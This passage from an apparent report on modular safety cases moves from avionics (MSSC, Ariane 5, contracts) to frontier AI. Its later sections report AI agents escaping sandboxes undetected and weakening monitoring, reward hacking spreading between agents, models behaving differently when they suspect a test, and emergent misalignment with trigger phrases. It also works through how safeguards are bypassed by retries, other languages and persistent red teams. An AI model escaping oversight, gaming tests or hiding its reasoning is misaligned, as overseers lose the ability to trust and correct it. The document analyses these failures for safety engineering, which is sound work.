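The working group refined its method through further trials and published it in 2012 as the Modular Software Safety Case (MSSC) process. Jaradat and colleagues summarise its eight steps. In the first four, engineers identify likely changes, divide the software and the safety case, write the modules and join them. In the other four, which apply when the system changes, they assess the effects, revise the affected modules, join them again and appraise the resulting safety case.

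Jaradat and colleagues found a gap in the fifth step, where engineers work out which claims and evidence a change affects. The guidance does not explain in detail how to do this, and its worked example shows only the results.

Their proposal is to label the evidence with more information. Each item has its own version number and a list of the inputs from which engineers produced it, such as a particular version of the code. The list can be written as

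m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)},

where each a is an input and each v is the version used. The evidence is out of date if any input now has a later version. Suppose engineers tested version 3.2 of a program and have since released version 3.3. The test report is then suspect until somebody repeats the test or shows that the difference does not matter.

Engineers can also trace indirect inputs. For example, a life test may provide a component's failure rate, which is used in a failure modes and effects analysis that supports a fault tree. If the component changes, engineers can follow this chain to see that the fault tree may be wrong, even though the fault tree does not cite the life test directly.

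Jaradat and colleagues demonstrate this on a fuel gauge for trucks made by Scania. In their hypothetical change, engineers add a display of how far the truck can travel on its remaining fuel. To make room for the new task, they merge the low-fuel warning into the program that estimates the fuel level. The analysis identifies the whole module about the old warning program, the claims about the software's internal interfaces, and two safety requirements whose breakdown has changed. It also marks an interface check and an interface test as out of date.

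In the example's records, the interface check lists version 1.0 of the code as its input, while the test lists version 3.2. If both entries refer to the same code, the check was already out of date before the change. People can easily overlook such a mismatch in a long document, but a program could detect it. In 2015, Jaradat and colleagues did the comparison by hand and left automation for future work.

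Version numbers can show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. For numerical claims, engineers can calculate in advance how much a figure can change before the claim no longer holds. Jaradat (2015), in *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts*, does this with fault trees and records the results in contracts. Suppose a system may fail at most 10 times in a million hours, and it fails if either a sensor or its software fails. If the sensor contributes 2 failures and the software 5, the sensor's rate could rise to 5 without the total exceeding the limit. If a contract records this margin, an engineer who later wants a cheaper sensor knows to check that its rate is no higher than 5.

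### Evidence of savings

Kelly, the working group, and Jaradat and colleagues all expected modular safety cases to make changes easier or cheaper to certify, but none reported a measured saving. Their evidence is design estimates, a trial with no reported changes, and a worked example.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found little empirical evidence for the benefits of safety cases in general, and described the wider adoption of modular ones as an open question. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share their data, and there are few controlled comparisons.

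The mission computer had a modular and a conventional safety case at the same time, which gave the group an unusual chance to make such a comparison. The group could have recorded the hours spent updating each one for the same set of changes, and compared the difference with the extra effort of building the modular case. The comparison would also need to cover errors, since an update that misses an affected claim may take less time than a correct one.

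Any saving also depends on the regulator. Kelly notes that the certification process has to give credit where contracts still hold after a change. If the regulator reviews the entire safety case again, the manufacturer loses much of the benefit of dividing it into modules.

### Ariane 5

Moving an unchanged component to a new setting can also invalidate a sound argument. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

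The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units to measure its orientation and movement, with practically the same software as on the earlier Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach this limit during the relevant part of the flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit.

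The failed conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which would be unlikely to disable both units at once. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

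Ariane 5 did not need the calculation that failed. The calculation was meant to align the unit before lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it continued into the flight so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers left the feature in to keep the software the same as on Ariane 4.

The software's developers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or well within the safe range. According to Lions, the large volume of documentation hid this assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it.

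In the earlier notation for joining modules, S is the set of trajectories for which the developers had reason to trust the unit, and R is the set on which Ariane 5 would use it. The reuse was justified only if R ⊆ S, but nobody compared the two sets. Because the relevant code had not changed, a check of version numbers would have prompted the comparison only if the developers had listed the Ariane 4 trajectory as an input to their analysis.

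### Whether a contract would have prevented the failure

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argue in *Design by Contract* that a contract in the code would probably have prevented the loss. The contract would have specified the largest value the conversion routine could accept, and reviewers would have checked every use of the routine against that limit.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that this would have happened. The developers considered the error improbable, so they might have omitted the condition or written it incorrectly. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example mistakenly treats the original number as an integer, although the failure occurred in converting a floating-point number, and it omits a lower limit. To calculate the largest value, reviewers would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory, which the specification did not contain. Garlington considers testing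 the integrated system a more reliable way to find the fault.

The inquiry's findings support part of each argument. Lions concludes that declaring the unit's limitations would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The report also says that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. The board recommended that engineers make all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

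A contract might therefore have helped reveal the problem, depending largely on what it recorded. The condition "the value must not exceed 32,767" would have helped only a reviewer who could calculate the value for the new rocket. A safety case contract with the context "on Ariane 4 trajectories" would have been easier to check, because any reader could see that Ariane 5 was a different rocket. Somebody would still have had to record that context and treat the difference as a reason to investigate.

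### Strong and weak contracts

A reusable component often behaves differently in different products. If its developers put every assumption into one contract, they may exclude products in which some of those assumptions are irrelevant. Sljivo therefore divides a component's contracts into strong and weak ones. The assumptions of a *strong contract* must hold in every product that uses the component, so its guarantees always apply. The assumptions of a *weak contract* may fail in some products, and its guarantees apply only where they hold.

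Sljivo's example is wheel-loader software that automatically moves the loading arm to a set position. An unintended movement could hurt somebody. In some loaders the position is fixed, so the software can check it internally. In others the operator chooses the position, and the software depends on other equipment to report that choice accurately. Each arrangement can have its own weak contract. A strong contract might require every loader to supply its ground speed correctly, because the software must not move the arm automatically above a certain speed.

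In symbols, let E be the set of behaviours that a product's other equipment and surroundings may show. Engineers can use the component there only if

E ⊆ A

for every strong contract (A, G). Weak contracts do not restrict E in this way, but the assumptions of each one must hold in at least one permitted product. Otherwise, its guarantee could never apply.

Engineers cannot simply check all the contracts together, because no loader satisfies the assumptions of both weak contracts. Sljivo offers two solutions. The engineers can select only the weak contracts whose assumptions hold in their loader. Alternatively, they can rewrite each weak contract (A, G) as

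(true, A ⇒ G),

which assumes nothing and guarantees G only if A holds. The second method lets them check every contract at once, but it does not show which guarantees apply in their loader. They still need to find out, because Sljivo attaches evidence to each contract, and the loader's safety case should use only the evidence that is relevant to it.

On Ariane 5, a strong contract with a limit on horizontal velocity would have ruled out using the unit unchanged. With a weak contract, the engineers could still have used the unit, but without its guarantee of correct orientation data during flight. The rocket's safety case would then have had an unsupported claim, which the engineers could have addressed by changing the software or switching off the alignment calculation at lift-off.

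Sljivo also gives rules for maintaining these contracts. If engineers add an assumption to a contract about timing, they need to review only the component's other contracts about timing. If they modify the component or the design of the system, they have to reassess all of the component's contracts. For the loader software, that includes the weak contract for a fixed arm position, even if the customer who asked for the modification makes only loaders in which the operator chooses the position.

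## Writing a frontier AI safety case in modules

People who write AI safety cases have also begun to describe their arguments as modular, but they usually mean less by the word than aircraft engineers do. Three recent methods offer arguments that developers can reuse or adapt. None defines what a module's interface must contain, how to compare the contexts of two modules, or how to record a contract between them.

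### Three published methods

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence into types. It combines these types into four patterns for problems that often arise with AI. One pattern is for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update, and the safety case's author has to supply evidence about the update process, a comparison with the previous version, and measurements that would reveal a decline. Another is for tasks with no agreed right answers, where the author argues that the AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

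Lee and colleagues describe a full safety case as "a network of reusable modules", and say developers can update each one independently. To reuse a module, an author substitutes a new claim and new evidence. Their method requires authors to state the conditions on each claim and asks them to declare which changes should trigger a new review. This information would be useful in a contract. But the method has no step for checking that two modules assume the same users, tools or model version. In one example, Lee and colleagues mention verified "interfaces between layers", but they don't define what such an interface contains.

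The case study uses only one pattern, so it does not test how modules join. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and in the trial an AI system based on GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two people, both below the 5% limit. If these are percentages of bids, the difference is less than one bid. To rely on the result, a department would have to show that real bids resemble the synthetic ones.

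*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, presents the method closest to aviation practice. It uses GSN's module symbols and proposes four main modules. The top one covers ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. It rests on one or more modules about whole systems, such as a vehicle or a hospital service. Each of these rests on modules about AI models, with one kind for models built for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models.

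The treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what should pass between these levels. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm a patient. In tests on past cases, an AI model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, whereas doctors had made them in 3%. The developers turned the clinical hazard into a requirement on the model, changed its training, and reduced the figure to 8%. An argument about the model's overall accuracy could have missed the hazard.

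Habli and colleagues insist that such links be traceable, and their arguments include context. However, the modules are templates, and the links between them show only which kind of module supports which. Whoever writes the actual safety case still has to fill in the templates, identify the individual claims that each link connects, compare their contexts and record why they match.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) presents a single argument in GSN, without modules. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath that goal are two hazards. The model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, during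 deployment and after deployment.

Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing safety cases by stage of development, as AISI researchers had suggested with a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages are too closely related. In one of their examples, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it not to help with weapons, but this training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users. A module about weapons could then be sound while the training it relies on weakens another module.

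This is a strong objection to reviewing parts of a case in isolation. Contracts and an interactions module are meant to deal with effects that cross module boundaries, but they work better when there are few of them. Dividing a case by development stage therefore looks unpromising, since the choice of training data affects almost every later claim.

| Method | Division of the argument | Interfaces | Comparison of contexts | Contracts |
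|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One reusable module for each pattern | Mentioned but not defined | Conditions within claims, but no comparison between modules | None |
| Habli and colleagues | Four main kinds of module in GSN | Links between modules, but no list of public goals | Context within each argument, but no procedure for comparing it | None |
| Feakins and colleagues | One argument, divided by hazard and stage | None | Not applicable, as there is only one argument | None |

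### Trying to reuse a published safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, show why the missing comparison of contexts matters. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. It wanted to write its product code with an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. One risk was *scheming*, in which the agent would secretly work against the people in charge of it. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that its model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, so the researchers tried to use that case as a supplier's part of RobotCorp's own.

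The claim's context did not match RobotCorp's. Google DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, so it could rest on assumptions about how well people and tools there oversee the model. RobotCorp had no reason to believe its own oversight was equivalent. The claim also concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion in damage, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. An agent that cannot cause $1 billion in damage might still cause $50 million.

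The team responded by restricting the agent to RobotCorp's product developers and adding controls to the process around them. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The company was fictional and the team had only 12 weeks, so nobody tested the new controls. Barrett and colleagues say that AI developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models that customers can build on, and recommend that they do.

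### A hypothetical service in five modules

The safety case below and all its numbers are hypothetical. A company offers version 1 of its model as a chat assistant that cannot run code or browse the web. Some people will send it "harmful requests", which in this example means requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Module | Public goal | Goal requiring support | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | The misuse risk is acceptable if at most 5% of harmful requests get useful help | The model has no tools beyond those in the tests | Version 1, used through chat |
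| Misuse safeguard | At most 2.3% of harmful requests get useful help | Every request and answer passes through the safeguard | English requests to version 1 |
| Serving infrastructure | Every request goes to version 1 and through the safeguard; the service enforces the settings for each account | Customers cannot change the routing | The company's own servers, up to the tested load |
| Deployment conditions | Customers cannot add tools or change the routing | The service enforces the settings for each account | Registered users of the chat assistant |
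| Interactions | The parts do not weaken one another's protection | Each team reports changes to its part before release | This combination of versions and settings |

A top-level argument combines the modules. It uses the 5% limit from the capability module and needs a further claim that the service stays within that limit.

Most of the goals in the third column have a match in the second. For example, the infrastructure module's claim about routing supports the safeguard module. The infrastructure and deployment modules rely on each other, but their claims need not be circular. The company can test directly whether the service enforces account settings, and the claims about tools and routing can then rest on those tests. The goal in the last row has no match, so the company would have to add a module on change management or leave the goal visibly unsupported.

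The 5% limit also depends on context, because the capability team chose it for an assistant without tools. An agent that runs code might do more damage each time a harmful request succeeds, so 5% could be too high for it even if the safeguard worked equally well.

### A contract for the safeguard

The safeguard's team sent 5,000 harmful test requests, and 100 of them, or 2%, got useful help. Another sample would have given a slightly different result, so the team allows for chance by using a one-sided 95% upper bound:

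0.02 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) ≈ 0.023.

The team wrote all its test requests in English and sent them all to version 1, while the top-level claim covers every harmful request that the service receives. An integrator who compared only the percentages would miss this difference and accept the match, since 2.3% is well below 5%.

Suppose that 30% of harmful requests fall outside this context, for instance because they are in other languages, and that nobody knows how the safeguard handles them. In the worst case, all of these requests get useful help. If *f* is the share outside the context, the total share that gets help is at most

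(1 − *f*) × 0.023 + *f*.

For *f* = 0.3, this is 0.7 × 2.3% + 30%, or about 32%, more than six times the limit. As with the earlier bound for uncertain claims, the true figure may be much lower, because the safeguard may work just as well in French as in English. The company needs evidence for that assumption before relying on it.

Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 0.027, so with the existing tests, the 5% limit holds only if at most about 2.7% of harmful requests fall outside the tested context.

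A routine engineering decision could push the service above this share. Suppose the infrastructure team tries out version 2 of the model by sending it 5% of traffic, including 5% of the harmful requests. The worst case is then 0.95 × 2.3% + 5%, or about 7.2%. The safeguard's test report is still accurate, but it no longer covers enough of the service.

### Enforcing the context

The company might check its records and find that only 2% of past harmful requests were in other languages. This would not be enough, because attackers who learn that the safeguard is weak in some language can switch to it, and the share outside the context could rise to nearly 100%. Past frequencies are a better guide to random hardware faults, which nobody is trying to cause.

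The service therefore has to enforce the context. It could send all traffic to version 1 and reject requests that are not in English. No language check is perfect, so let *g* be the share of non-English requests that it lets through. Even if all of those succeed, the total share of harmful requests that get help is at most

(1 − *f*) × 0.023 + *f* × *g*.

Whatever the value of *f*, this cannot exceed the larger of 2.3% and *g*. A check that lets through at most 5% of non-English requests is therefore good enough, even if attackers send nothing else. The infrastructure team can test whether the check meets this standard, but not which languages attackers will choose next year.

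The check has to meet the standard for every kind of request, not just on average. Suppose it misses half the requests in one language and none in 49 others. If the team tests all 50 equally, the average miss rate is 1%, but attackers who discover the weak language will get half their requests past the check. The team also needs to test requests that mix languages or hide their meaning in a code.

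Another option is to test the safeguard in more languages. The company would then need to show that the safeguard lets through at most 5% of harmful requests in each one, because attackers could move entirely to the weakest language. A rate of about 11% across the other languages would meet the overall limit only if those languages never made up more than 30% of harmful requests.

The 2.3% figure may not hold for English requests either, because it applies only to requests chosen the way the test team chose them. An attacker who discovers the wording of one of the 100 successful requests can send it repeatedly, and most of those attempts may succeed. AISI recommends that safety cases specify details such as whether a *red team*, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards, could keep refining its attacks. Here, that information belongs in the context of the safeguard's public goal. If real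 attackers are more persistent than the testers were, the contract has another gap that the language check does not close.

The company could record the contract like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal requiring support | At most 5% of harmful requests get useful help |
| Public goal from the safeguard module | At most 2.3% of harmful requests get useful help in the tested context |
| Public goals from the infrastructure module | Every request goes to version 1 and through the safeguard; the language check lets through at most 5% of requests in any other language |
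| Context | English, version 1, and attacks like those the red team tried |
| Reasoning | The total stays below 5% whatever mix of languages attackers choose |
| Reasons to reopen the contract | A new model version, safeguard or language; a change to the routing; a new kind of attack |

The infrastructure module did not originally offer the claim about the language check. The company noticed the need for it only when comparing the safeguard's context with that of the top-level claim.

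### Retries and persistent users

Even with this contract in place, the infrastructure could undermine the safeguard. Suppose the server treats a missing answer as a technical fault and asks the model again, up to five times in all. When the safeguard blocks a harmful answer, the server sees no answer and tries again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

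1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Every attempt goes through the safeguard, as the infrastructure team promised. The safeguard's team measured its rate correctly, but without retries. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure may be lower than one calculated by assuming independence. The interactions module should cover this problem, which the company could solve by having the server distinguish a blocked answer from a fault.

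Users can also retry. On the same assumption, someone who sends 50 different harmful requests has a 64% chance of getting useful help at least once, even though only 2% of requests succeed. A limit on the share of requests that succeed can therefore allow a much larger share of attackers to succeed. If one success is enough to cause serious harm, the capability team has to word its limit differently. The deployment module might then need to show that the company suspends accounts after a few blocked requests.

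### Who would supply each part

DO-297's roles help show who could write these modules and who would have to check the joins.

| Role in DO-297 | Nearest role in AI | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and module suppliers | Model developer | Capability and safeguard tests, conditions of use, known weaknesses |
| Application supplier | Deployer that builds a product on the model | The product's tools, instructions, languages and intended users |
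| IMA system integrator | Whichever company combines the model, safeguards and product | Contracts and the interactions module |
| Certification applicant | Company responsible for releasing the product | The complete safety case |
| Certification authority | Regulator | A decision on what earlier evidence the company may reuse |
| Maintenance organisation | Team that runs and updates the service | Records of incidents and changes |

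Independent evaluators, who test models for developers or governments, do not exactly match any of the six roles. They could supply evidence for the capability and safeguard modules, but they would need to know the deployment conditions to choose relevant tests. An evaluator who tests the model without its safeguards can support a claim about capability but not the claim that only 2.3% of harmful requests succeed.

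One company may take several roles, as in aviation. A developer that sells its model to other companies over the internet usually runs the servers too, so the deployer depends on it for both the model and the routing. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer may update such a model without notice, which would take every request outside the safeguard's tested context. The deployer therefore needs the developer to commit to keeping version 1 available, or at least to announcing changes early enough for new tests.

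The developer would also have to report known weaknesses, much as an avionics supplier passes on its open problem reports. In the example, these include the 100 requests that succeeded. Deployers could use them to improve their own monitoring, but publishing them would help attackers. The developer might share them confidentially, or give them to an evaluator who tests each deployer's product.

Lee and colleagues propose infrastructure for this kind of exchange. One tool would help developers build safety cases, another would help government bodies or accredited third parties check them, and a registry would store the verified versions. The registry could make it easier to find out which version of a model somebody has assessed. A regulator would still have to decide whether an entry lets the next applicant skip any work.

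### Credit for earlier assessments

The European Union already lets developers reuse some safety work. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and *AI Act Documents* describes the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code must normally have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

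Comparing the models depends on benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. A company usually has this information only about its own models. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains three models at once, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little further work to do on them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes a section on the subject in an example safety framework for developers.

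The EU exemption resembles incremental acceptance, because earlier work on one model reduces the work required for the next. But it applies to a whole model, not to a separate part such as a safeguard or a server system. It also covers a different model that is sufficiently similar, usually from the same company, whereas an FAA letter of acceptance covers only an unchanged part. The exemption is therefore of little use to a customer like RobotCorp, which needs evidence about its own use of another company's model.

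An exemption would not show that the safeguard's contract is met either. If the company in the example releases a smaller model, version 1S, and shows that it is similarly safe to version 1, it may be able to skip the external evaluation, but its 5,000 safeguard tests still cover only version 1. The smaller model might be less able to help with an attack but easier to trick into trying.

The company may not need to repeat all 5,000 tests. If it sends 200 harmful requests to version 1S and 4 get useful help, the measured rate is again 2%, and an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 4.5%. This is still below 5%, but only about 0.5% of harmful requests could then fall outside the tested context, compared with 2.7% after the full set of tests.

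## Testing whether AI systems allow separate argument

The safety case for the hypothetical chat assistant is modeled on those used in avionics. Avionics engineers can make a separate safety argument for each program because partitioning lets failures spread only along declared paths, a program behaves in flight as it did on the test bench, and updating one program does not change the others. AI developers cannot assume that any of these conditions holds, although some parts of an AI system come much closer to meeting them than others.

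### Barriers around the model but not inside it

A language model's abilities to write code, answer medical questions and refuse harmful requests all come from one set of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Nothing inside the model separates these abilities the way a memory management unit separates programs on an aircraft computer. A developer therefore cannot put one ability in a partition and show that a fault there will not affect the others. The safety case can have separate modules on coding and medical advice, but no mechanism in the model enforces that boundary.

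The software around the model is more like an aircraft's, because servers, account settings, filters and tools are separate programs that engineers can keep apart with ordinary operating systems. Engineers can also run an AI agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access and do.

Unlike a faulty avionics program, however, an AI agent may actively look for a way out. AISI tested this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), using simulated sandboxes and a monitor that saw only the agents' actions. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 0.36 × 0.45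 = 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

AISI tested this version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A well-built sandbox may therefore contain capable models, but claiming that a particular sandbox does so requires evidence from tests in which such models try to escape it. OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to weaken the monitoring of its internal workloads, according to 凤凰网科技.

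### Cheating that spread along a declared path

Partitioning does not help when a failure travels along a path the designers intended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such a path, with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it returned the wrong answer only for the faulty test's input.

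The agents worked in private copies of the task. In the team experiments, they could also read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, an automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so a cheat earned the label and a correct program did not. These are the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

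| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Suppose a company has four agents attempt the same task and treats their agreement as a sign that the answer is sound. If one agent cheats and each of the others independently has a 33% chance of cheating, all three will also cheat about 4% of the time (0.33³). If they have seen the first agent's accepted cheat, each has a 94% chance of cheating, and all three will cheat about 83% of the time (0.94³).

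Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A safety case module based on tests of single agents could accurately claim a cheating rate of 7% in the context "working alone". An integrator who compared contexts would notice that this one doesn't cover teams. But nobody could have predicted the 94% cheating rate in teams from the single-agent tests, so the interactions module needs its own tests of whole teams. Rushby's scheme for aircraft suggests that each agent should guarantee that it will keep to the rules even when its teammates have broken them.

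Claude Opus 5.5 came close to showing this. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If the cases were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

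Other results suggest that engineers can limit the spread by changing what passes between agents. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, versus 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In one experiment without labels, a cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the record had labeled the cheat "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends withholding that label until the code has passed hidden tests.

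The setting was artificial, since every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could complete, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In a Google DeepMind study, an agent came up with the first cheat itself, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were writing mathematical proofs, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. Other agents came across the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

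Outside experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that appeared to spread through a message board, but the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

### Whether behaviour in tests carries over to use

An AI model has the same weights in tests and in use, but its behaviour depends on its input, which may contain signs that it is in a test. In one of AISI's tests, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

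A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's own audits looked for a stronger effect, using interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge found, in 43% of transcripts, that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

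It is not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people were simulated, so in this case the belief that it was in a test may have made its behaviour worse. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

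XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A safety case could count better training as an improvement, but greater awareness would mean that the tests had become less informative.

For a safety case contract, whether the model believes it is in a test becomes part of the context. Let *p* be the upper bound on failures in tests, and let *δ* be the most by which the failure rate in use could exceed the rate in tests because of that belief. If the tests otherwise match the conditions of use, then

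failure rate in use ≤ *p* + *δ*.

For the hypothetical chat assistant, *p* was 2.3% and the limit was 5%, so *δ* must be no more than 2.7 percentage points. This adds a goal to the safeguard's contract, and repeating the same tests will not establish it. Sending 50,000 requests instead of 5,000 would make *p* more precise but leave *δ* unknown.

The company could count only the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of the 5,000 runs, 200 would be left. Four failures in 200 would still meet the 5% limit, as in the tests of version 1S. But those 200 runs may involve unusual requests, and the model may recognise a test without writing that down.

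Anthropic's researchers have also tried to measure the effect more directly. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, they look for unspoken awareness in the model's internal activity and study what happens when they suppress it. A small change in behaviour would be some evidence that *δ* is small, provided the method finds and suppresses that awareness.

Developers can also read the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable as evidence. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. For earlier models, the figure was at most 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they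 had expected.

Behavioural tests are still useful for finding faults. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. A failed test can therefore refute a guarantee, but a passed test supports it less than it would for an engine controller. Tests of the chat assistant's account settings and routing keep their usual value because those modules are conventional software.

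### Why retraining is hard to contain

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples to change how it performs a particular task. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent misalignment* (2025) that the effects can spread far beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, for instance, or gave dangerous advice.

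When the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone did not produce the effect. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase appeared and almost never otherwise, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

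Later work found similar effects in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. When the model later worked on a research codebase, it tried to sabotage code meant to prevent such cheating. Standard safety training made it appear safe in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models with a score or balance in view. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff to the detriment of the real task, even in subject areas that the training had not covered.

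There is also evidence that developers can limit the spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented it by adding one line to the training instructions saying that the cheating was acceptable. They suggest that the model had learned from its earlier training to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the line broke this association. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes this explanation but objects that a fix that depends on how a prompt is worded is not a real fix. Even if the method works reliably, a safety case would need evidence that it worked for the particular retraining.

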